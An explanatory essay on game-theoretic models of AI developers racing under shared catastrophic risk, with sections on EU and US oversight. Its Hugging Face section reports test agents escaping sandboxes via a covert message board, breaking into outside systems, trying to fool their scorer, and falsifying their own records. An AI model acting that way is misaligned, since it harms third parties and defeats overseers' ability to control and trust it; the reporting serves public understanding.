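# How competing AI developers handle shared catastrophic risk when no common authority binds them

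## Private decisions and shared catastrophic risk

A frontier developer is a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. As of December 2026, the leaders are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Senior staff from all three, as well as from Meta and the newer company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. Chinese companies also compete, including Z.ai, which offers open-weight models that anyone can download and run.

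Each AI developer decides for itself how fast to train stronger models, how to use a new model internally, and when and to whom to release it. Outsiders usually see only the release, but a model can do harm before then, and if it is capable enough, the harm could reach people who never dealt with the company, including its competitors. A shared catastrophic risk is a chance of very large harm that one developer creates and that all developers and the public bear. No institution has authority over every company that can create such a risk. Economists and game theorists studied the same problem in overused commons, bank runs and arms races long before AI, and most of the ideas in the AI debate come from that work.

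An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who did not take part in it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a Volkswagen recall over a faulty brake part that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car. Buyers can refuse an unsafe car or pay less for it. Pedestrians can do neither, so a carmaker tends to spend less on protecting them than their safety is worth. Internalising a risk means making the party that creates it bear its expected cost, which is the size of the possible loss multiplied by its probability.

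### A game for two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once between racing (developing at full speed) and pacing (holding progress to a rate that safety work can match). The payoffs below are invented and in arbitrary units. If one or both race, each developer has an expected loss of h from disaster, because a disaster that A causes harms B too. A 1% chance of losing 100 units gives h = 1, and a 4% chance gives h = 4.

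| Choices | Payoffs (A, B) | If h = 1 | If h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 7, 7 | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |
| A races, B paces | 10 − h, 3 − h | 9, 2 | 6, −1 |
| A paces, B races | 3 − h, 10 − h | 2, 9 | −1, 6 |
| Both race | 6 − h, 6 − h | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |

Leaving h aside, a developer that races alone takes business from its rival and gets 10, while the rival gets 3. If both race, they spend more and neither gains an advantage, so each gets 6 instead of the 7 it would get if neither raced.

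When B races, A gets 3 − h by pacing and 6 − h by racing. Racing is better by 3 however large h is, because B has already created the danger and A's restraint would not remove it. When B paces, A gets 7 by pacing and 10 − h by racing, so racing is better only if h is below 3.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own choice. At h = 1, the only equilibrium is for both to race, which leaves them with 5 each when they could have had 7 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, for any number of parties, these two conditions guarantee a single equilibrium that is worse for all of them than cooperation.

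At h = 4, a developer that breaks away from mutual pacing lowers its payoff from 7 to 6, so mutual pacing becomes an equilibrium. Mutual racing remains one too. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each party prefers to cooperate if and only if it expects the other to. By pacing instead of racing, A gains h − 3 if B paces and loses 3 if B races. If A assigns probability q to B pacing, pacing has the higher expected payoff when q(h − 3) > 3(1 − q), which simplifies to q > 3/h. At h = 4, A must be more than 75% sure that B will pace. The switch between the two games comes at h = 3, where a developer facing a pacing rival gets 7 whether it paces or races.

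It is unclear which game the real companies are in. Dasdan argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma when certain payoff conditions hold, and judges those conditions qualitatively. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by company employees, says that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. That fits both games, because a developer that paces while its rival races gets the worst payoff in either. Telling the games apart would require estimating h and how much each developer trusts the others.

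The table leaves out the public's loss. Suppose that racing also exposes everyone else to an expected loss of 1,000, while the developers' payoffs stay the same. At h = 1, a developer that abandons mutual pacing still gains 2, while its rival loses 5 and the public loses 1,000. At h = 4, mutual pacing would protect the public, but only because the developers fear harm to themselves. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time of writing, caution that a purely profit-driven company is an abstraction, because the people who run and work for companies care about harm to others. That concern raises h, but it would have to be very strong to bring h anywhere near the public's loss.

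Two racers are probably more dangerous than one, and pacing probably carries some risk. The table simplifies by assuming neither is true.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. No human had directed these agents to attack anyone. OpenAI was measuring their hacking skill on ExploitGym, a set of test problems in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to a research model that the company kept for internal use. For the test, the models ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have.

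OpenAI placed the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access, and meant to keep them apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions by turning a shared service for installing software into a message board and a route to the internet. They posted the first message on 12 May, during training. One internal team noticed some of this in late May. Other staff dealt with an outage of the service in early July but did not see what it implied, and OpenAI resumed testing after repairs. By 8 July agents had set up the message board again, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face.

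When Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were behind it. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened. An alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, which found OpenAI's link to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI announced the link on 21 July. In the meantime, the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

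The harm was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counts five customer datasets among the material the agents reached. Most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, though OpenAI's models got into four accounts on four publicly available services. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. These costs were an externality, because they resulted from a test in which Hugging Face had no say.

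OpenAI asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that the message board had about 1,200 agents, with more than 70,000 messages and files between them. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

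The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had little need to steal answers, because within hours of finding one another they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the attack added nothing to their scores. METR also found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and that agents had falsified their own records in small ways in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

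METR acknowledges limits to these findings. OpenAI defined the scope of the inquiry, which dealt mostly with 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier episodes in training, the later break-in at OpenAI itself and the company's remedies. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The researchers had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

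The July events were not a catastrophe, and linking them to catastrophic risk requires extrapolation. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), grants in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay calling for slower development, that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he argues that a more capable swarm with the same disposition could have done catastrophic damage. He fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. The July events don't show how likely this is. They are much better evidence for the narrower claim that a developer can endanger outsiders with a model it has never released, and can fail to notice for days. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's at about the same time, according to the Washington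 Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

### Partial authorities

Here, a collective institution means one with authority over every developer. It could be a regulator that can order any developer to slow down, an international body created by treaty, or a claims fund that collects money from developers and pays the people they injure. Any of these could change the payoffs in the table by making a developer that races bear more of the losses it causes. As of December 2026, no such institution exists, though the European Union and the United States each have part of one.

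On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, a branch of the European Commission, began enforcing the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control and cyber offence among these risks. Under *Article 93* of the Act, in the text published by the Commission, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its obligations, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may also ask for measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern. Under *Article 101* of the same text, a provider that fails to comply, or that withholds information or access to the model, faces a fine. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,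 whichever is higher, so it depends on the size of the company and not on the size of a possible disaster.

The July attack has become the first serious test of these powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission had so far sent the two companies only requests for information and was assessing their replies, and that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The Act exempts research activities, and the model chiefly responsible for the attack was a research model that OpenAI had not put on the market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as failures of risk assessment, but legal experts have questioned this reading. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* also cites a finding by Pour Demain, a policy group, that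 the AI Office's projected staff and budget look inadequate for the work.

American authority is less clear. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the most capable models. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, describes a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Officials were also to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. According to another law firm, Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be covered. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing.

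Within days the government used compulsion anyway. It used export controls to ban foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new public model, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. Lawfare reported in October that Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June and that they returned on 1 July. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only, and Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a policy of case-by-case interventions without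 clear rules.

So the US government can hold back a release when it chooses to. But a company cannot plan around a rule it has never seen, and it cannot count on that rule to restrain its rivals. Cooperation in an assurance game depends on that expectation. Both June interventions concerned who could use a finished model. Neither limited how fast a company trains its next model or what it tests in-house, and in-house testing led to the attack on Hugging Face. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced development itself, but it has not become law.

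## How competition raises the risk each developer accepts

Real developers have more choices than racing or pacing. A company can cut a week of testing, release a model a month early or move staff from safety work to products. Each step gives it some advantage over rivals and adds some danger. Economists and AI researchers have modeled how much risk competitors accept when each decides for itself.

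### Giving up safety to win

Much of this work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk depends only on the winner's precautions.

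A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works. The enmity e is how much a team minds a rival's success. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is small, the teams are so close in capability that a little less safety can decide the race. The only drawback of safety in this model is a worse position in the race, so a team without rivals would choose s = 1.

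In one example, two teams have e = 1 and µ = 1.5, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If team A lowers its safety level, s, by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.67 percentage points. Winning is worth s more to A than losing, so the gain is 0.01s/1.5. But A would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now faces an extra 0.01 chance of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. A stops lowering its safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = 0.75. B reasons the same way, so the chance of disaster is 25%.

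Neither team gains from this. Each still wins half the time, but its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen complete safety. The result is like the prisoner's dilemma, except that each team chooses from a range of safety levels instead of between two options.

For n teams in the same state of ignorance, the equilibrium is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which every team knows everyone's. At µ = 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

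| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With enmity at e = 0.5 and the importance of capability at µ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

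In every row, the safest condition is ignorance, in which teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by gambling on low safety. When everyone knows everyone's capability, a leader that is ahead of the second team by Δ chooses s = Δ/e, up to 1, so it takes few precautions if its lead is narrow. The first two rows show that whether this shared knowledge is worse than each team knowing only its own capability depends partly on enmity.

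### What rivals know about one another

Two of these assumptions are extreme: that the smallest advantage guarantees a win, and that a losing team can do no harm. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relax both in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models a race between two states. In their model, a lead only improves a state's odds of winning, and they call the strength of this effect decisiveness. When decisiveness is low, the outcome depends mostly on luck and a state gains little by cutting safety, so states keep their precautions. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, and at the extreme the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

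Decisiveness also affects whether it is dangerous for states to know each other's capabilities. States compete less when they learn that one is far ahead, because cutting corners would not change who wins, but they cut safety sharply when they learn they are level. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only if decisiveness is above 6. At that value, a performance lead of 0.1, on a scale where capability runs to 1.44, gives the leader odds of about 1.8 to 1 of winning. If the path to a technology is less predictable than that, public knowledge is safer.

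The same article offers cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built up its own missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned of its mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A mistaken belief about a hidden programme had driven the race. In the satellite race, the United States reacted to a public demonstration. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the first American satellite followed four months later. These cases were chosen to illustrate the article's model, so they are weak evidence that the model is right.

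Frontier developers can test one another's released systems but can only guess at what rivals have in-house. The model implies that if progress is quick and a small lead is worth a lot, finding out that a rival is equally advanced could increase the risk.

The race becomes more dangerous if the loser can also cause harm. In the example with two teams, suppose that the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's. Taking more care then gives a team only half as much added protection when it wins, so each team free-rides by taking less care and relying on its rival's precautions. Each team's safety falls from 0.75 to 0.375, and the chance of disaster rises from 25% to 62.5%. This version fits AI better than the original, since the attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a model that OpenAI had never released.

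### Does the size of the disaster matter?

One might expect a large enough danger to frighten every developer into waiting. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may have no such effect. In this model, two rivals could each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and the leader takes a prize V. Otherwise both rivals lose D. If the follower gets no part of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

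- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose that π = 0.8, the prize V = 20, I = 8 and the damage from a disaster D = 100. The leader expects −12 and the follower −20, so each would rather lead, although both would get 0 if nobody deployed. Raising D to 1,000 changes the payoffs to −192 and −200, and leading is still better by 8. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which rivals deploy despite expecting a loss. With D at 100, that range runs from V = 10 to V = 35. With D at 1,000, it runs from 10 to 260. A worse disaster therefore widens the range without raising the minimum prize at which rivals deploy.

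The expected loss h cancels in the same way in the payoff table for developers A and B, because once B races, A compares 6 − h with 3 − h.

This argument holds only if the rival would go ahead anyway, just as soon and just as dangerously. If B is pacing, A compares 7 with 10 − h, and h does not cancel. Tan acknowledges this in discussing a 2025 RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable once the cost of disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan answers that the players in that model choose before the race begins, whereas AGI developers are already in one. That may be true of AI, but it is an assumption about what rivals will do, and much of the result depends on it.

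A's restraint may make a disaster less likely even when B is racing. In the payoff table, two racers are no more dangerous than one. Suppose instead that a second racer adds an expected loss of k to each developer. If B races, A now gets 6 − h − k by racing and still gets 3 − h by pacing, so pacing is better once k is above 3. With h and k both at 4, each developer does better by pacing whatever the other does, so neither races.

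Delay can have a similar effect. Safety improves with research time in Tan's model, but D cancels out because leading and following are compared at the same moment. If A holds back and B deploys later, when π has reached 0.9, the follower expects −10 in the example with D at 100. This is better than the leader's −12, so A would wait. A larger D would strengthen A's reason to wait.

Restraint can also raise the danger. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, argued in May 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would narrow its lead over China and leave less slack for safety work when it mattered most. He was commenting on Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), an essay in favour of holding off until AGI is much more likely to be safe. Shulman's argument matches the formula s = Δ/e, in which a smaller lead means less safety. Another commenter replied that China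 might slow down too, because it felt less hurried or because it depended on copying American models. Shulman saw some truth in the point about copying but still expected the gap to narrow.

### How much of the risk a developer counts

A developer has too little reason to hold back even when doing so would reduce the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each choose how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. Each lab's work adds to the hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. A lab that slows down therefore reduces its own risk as well as everyone else's. But a disaster would destroy the business of all three, and each lab counts only its own loss, a third of the total.

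Each lab also hopes to take a commercial prize from the others by arriving early. A racing lab will accept one more month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over time) by at least about 0.083. Under a common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. Of the racing lab's 0.083, 0.0025 comes from impatience, 0.005 from disregard for the other labs' losses, and 0.075 from the contest for the prize.

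Gan applies this to the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field:

| Conditions | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three labs race | 75% |
| The labs compete for the prize, but each counts the full loss its own work causes | 33% |
| Arriving early does not help to win the prize, and each lab counts only its own loss | 12% |
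| One rule sets the same pace for all | 6% |

The race lasts 18 months, and the common rule extends the period to 69 months. Disregard for part of the damage and competition for the prize together explain the race, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the damage gives three times as much weight, relative to that damage, to everything it gains from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

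The 18 months and the 75% come from a hypothetical worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set how strongly labs compete in the model so that racing labs would behave as that example assumed. The model therefore is not evidence that real companies compete this strongly. It is more useful for showing how the pressures combine and how labs respond to better safety research. In the model, making that research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same speed. But racing labs would use part of the improvement to go faster, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

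Gan also considers labs that publish every capability finding immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Revealing only how capable each lab is, by contrast, can intensify a race. Full, immediate publication is far from current practice. Gan notes that releases come late, that labs keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

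### When developers judge the risk differently

Rivals may disagree about how dangerous their work is, and each may think itself the safer one, though at least one of them must then be wrong. In Tan's model, this belief gives a developer a reason to hurry. If a developer thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 70%, and the loss from disaster, D, is 100, then deploying first lowers its expected loss by 10. Since deployment costs only 8, it would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this benefit the saviour premium, and it grows with the size of the disaster. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI. A developer that thought its rival safer would have a reason to let it go first.

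Differences in how much rivals want to win can have an even larger effect. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models developers that each choose how tightly to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make a technology stronger, but if the least restricted one passes some unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A developer with tighter restrictions than a rival is therefore no safer and is less likely to win. So it loosens its restrictions to match the rival's.

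At that point Tan's cancellation no longer holds. Any developer that went further would add to the danger, and would have to weigh this against a better chance of winning. The developer that values winning most relative to avoiding catastrophe is the most willing to go further. In equilibrium all developers match one another, and the level they share depends only on that developer's preferences.

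Polborn's formula shows how much one developer can raise the risk of catastrophe. Suppose two developers compete, a 10% stronger technology makes its developer about a 17-to-1 favorite to win, and risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. If each developer values winning at 1% of what it would lose in a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is 7%. If one of them values winning at 10% of that loss, the chance rises to 42%, and the other's caution does not reduce it. These are best-case figures, because there is always another equilibrium in which every developer drops all restrictions.

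The developers in Polborn's model agree about the probabilities and differ only in what they want, but optimism about risk would have much the same effect. A developer that thinks the next step is nearly safe will take it sooner. If its more worried rivals then hold back, they will lose the contest without removing the danger, so they end up accepting a risk they would never have chosen.

The models differ on whether more competitors raise the risk. In Polborn's example, going from two developers to five lowers the risk from 42% to 32%, because a small step is less likely to beat four rivals than one. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. All the danger in Polborn's model comes from the loosest technology, while every lab in Gan's contributes some. Gan's main calculation also holds the industry's total hazard fixed at any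 given speed, so each extra lab accounts for less of it. When each new lab adds its own hazard instead, total risk still rises in the cases calculated. A merger between two developers could therefore lower or raise the risk, depending on whether the main threat is one especially reckless company or the accumulated risk from all of them.

### Whether the race is a trap

These models explain why a developer might not slow down alone. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks why the developers don't agree to slow down together. Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have all said that AI poses a huge risk. They are rich, powerful and good at getting things done, and one of them is a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. Grace thinks that if they wanted a pause, they could probably get others to cooperate and work out how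 to verify and enforce it. China's leader would also have to take part, but Grace questions whether that is impossible.

Her objection is strongest if the developers are in an assurance game, because talking could build the trust they need. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still have a reason to break the agreement. Gan's three-lab model gives labs such a reason, since any lab would gain by going faster than the common pace. But Gan's labs choose their pace only once. Firms that can respond to one another over time have more options, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

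The chief executives may also have less freedom than Grace suggests. Much of their power depends on investors who expect rapid progress, and a chief executive who stopped might lose the job or the funding. Some chief executives also distrust one another. These obstacles make an agreement harder but do not show that it is impossible, and "arms race" is too vague an answer to Grace's question. However, Grace does not propose a way to police a pause.

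Matthew Barnett, another commenter on Sharpe's essay, doubts that there is a trap. Sharpe wrote that everyone might privately think the race madness while nobody wanted to be the one to urge caution. Barnett replied that developers cannot shift the risk of extinction onto outsiders as a factory can dump its waste into a river, because their founders and staff would die too and their shares would be worthless. The main benefits of AI, such as higher incomes and earlier medical advances, would also reach far beyond the winning company. Barnett concludes that the developers' incentives are already close to society's. On this view, companies move fast because they expect large benefits or think the risk is small, and their critics disagree with them about facts and forecasts.

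Barnett is right that a developer has a great deal to lose, but its own loss is a small part of everyone's, which is the problem in Gan's model. The benefits to outsiders do support Barnett's argument, since a company that ignored them would tend to develop AI too slowly. However, part of the reward depends on being ahead of competitors. A company whose models are a few months behind may have to sell them at a loss while the leader earns large profits. If its rivals already create a 10% chance of disaster, adding another percentage point to stay in business can seem worthwhile, and its rivals can then make the same calculation starting from 11%.

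Barnett's explanation is also compatible with a trap. If the most optimistic developer goes ahead because it sincerely thinks the risk is low, the others may follow only because they are competing with it.

One way to tell the explanations apart is to see whether developers support rules that would slow everyone, including themselves. A company that races only because of its rivals should want such rules, while one that thinks the current pace is worth the risk should oppose them, however much it trusts its competitors. Amodei's essay and the employees' July statement are some evidence that developers race only because of their rivals. But the employees signed for themselves, and a company gives up much less by making a public appeal than by slowing down.

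## When rivals restrain themselves without an authority

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he would probably support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" between rivals. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what makes coordination so hard.

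An agreement is self-enforcing if each party does better by keeping it, so it can hold without an outside enforcer. In the payoff table for developers A and B, mutual pacing is self-enforcing at h = 4 but not at h = 1. At h = 1, each developer needs another reason to hold back, and the usual candidate is how its rival would respond if it didn't.

### Repeated play

Suppose that A and B play the h = 1 game repeatedly. In each round they get 7 each if both pace and 5 each if both race, and a developer that races alone gets 9. Both follow a rule called a grim trigger, under which they pace until someone races and then race in every later round. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Pacing forever is worth 7/(1 − δ). Racing now brings 9 in this round and 5 in every later round, for a total of 9 + 5δ/(1 − δ). Pacing is at least as good when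 δ is 0.5 or more.

Slow detection weakens the threat. If B needs two rounds to notice, A collects 9 twice, and δ must be at least 0.71.

A grim trigger also turns a single misreading into a permanent race. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can keep an error from starting a spiral of distrust, but forgiveness also weakens the deterrent against cheating. If A and B return to pacing after one round of punishment, each gains by breaking away at any δ below 1. With two rounds of punishment, δ must be at least 0.62 to deter breaking away.

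The weight δ also reflects the chance of another round. Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid progress could make AI development resemble a one-round game, which would remove much of the reason to cooperate. Racing in every round remains an equilibrium as well.

### A race against a rising safety threshold

When the game in the table is repeated, every round of racing is equally dangerous. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the same two economists, Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia, the danger depends on how far capabilities are ahead of safety.

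Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, disaster can strike at a hazard rate that may grow as the firm gets further above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Even during a pause, existing models remain risky until the threshold catches up.

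A firm with capability A₁ facing a rival with capability A₂ earns exp(αA₁ − βA₂) per unit of time, so its profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Each discounts future profits at rate r, and development costs nothing.

The paper compares racing with pacing. A firm that races goes at full speed in every situation. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they are level but somewhat above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and a firm that is ahead does whatever is best for itself, which often means waiting for its rival.

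With a constant hazard λ above the threshold, the results fall into three regions:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, and racing in every situation is not.

If the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make joint racing worth as much to the firms as it is under the rising hazard.

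#### A worked case

Take the invented values α = 0.5, β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and r = 0.25, with time in years. If both firms pace along the threshold, their profits grow by g(α − β), or 10% a year, with no risk. Profits that start at 1 a year are then worth 1/(0.25 − 0.10), or about 6.7. If both race, profits grow at 20% a year but may end at any moment, with hazard λ, so they are worth 1/(0.25 − 0.20 + λ) = 1/(0.05 + λ). The two values are equal at λ = 0.1. Above that hazard, both firms would rather pace together than race together.

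This comparison shows only what the firms prefer as a pair. Pacing is an equilibrium only if neither firm can gain by speeding up alone. Suppose that A speeds up. B sees this at once and, being behind, races too, so A never builds a meaningful lead and gets roughly the payoff from joint racing. Pacing is therefore an equilibrium when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.1, which matches the earlier figure only because B responds instantly.

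Whether racing in every situation is an equilibrium depends on a separate condition. When the firms are level and B always races, A cannot make anyone safer by slowing down, because B carries the frontier past the threshold. But a leader at the threshold can avoid the hazard λ for as long as it stays ahead by advancing at speed g instead of 1, which reduces its profit growth by (1 − g)α = 0.25 a year. Once λ exceeds 0.25, the leader prefers to slow down even against a rival that never will, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

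Between 0.1 and 0.25, the firms are in something like an assurance game. Both prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it alone. In one of the paper's examples, which uses different numbers, a leader that slows for a rival that keeps racing ends up with 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

Pacing also has to begin early enough. At λ = 0.2, the paper's formulas imply that two evenly matched firms will pause if they are less than about 1.0 above the threshold, a gap that safety progress closes in two years. If they are further above it, the lost growth and continued danger during a pause outweigh its benefit, and they keep racing.

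The strategies in these three regions depend only on the firms' current positions. Fudenberg and Koh also allow threats based on past behavior, including the grim trigger, a threat to retaliate forever. For hazards up to the upper cutoff, they show that firms that start tied at the threshold can sustain permanent pacing exactly when each prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every later level of capability. The grim trigger therefore does not lower the hazard at which permanent pacing becomes possible.

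### Safety progress, patience and hidden work

Faster safety progress favors restraint, because firms that pace can then move faster and have less to gain from racing. In the worked case, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both cutoffs, to 0.05 and 0.125. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium at low enough risk, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

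Patience helps only if the hazard grows as the race goes on, because a patient firm then gives more weight to the later, more dangerous years. With a constant hazard, as in the worked case, the discount rate does not affect the cutoffs.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder. In the last part of the paper, a firm's new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when the firm deploys it, after a lag L. A firm that secretly races builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. Solving the paper's equation for the worked case gives the longest lag at which pacing survives:

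| Hazard rate per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.12 | 0.9 years |
| 0.15 | 2.4 years |
| 0.20 | 5.9 years |
| 0.25 or more | Pacing survives at any lag |

The lengths come from invented numbers, but they show how sensitive restraint is to secrecy when the firms only slightly prefer pacing. Joint racing also remains a possible outcome at every lag, however high the hazard, under the weaker equilibrium test in this part of the paper.

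Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator (an independent assessor with continuing, employee-like access). This seems to conflict with the models in which learning that a rival is equally advanced intensifies the race. The results differ because states in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues choose their safety level only once, so they cannot use what they learn to respond when a rival breaks an agreement. Openness about capabilities is most useful to firms that already have some understanding with each other to protect.

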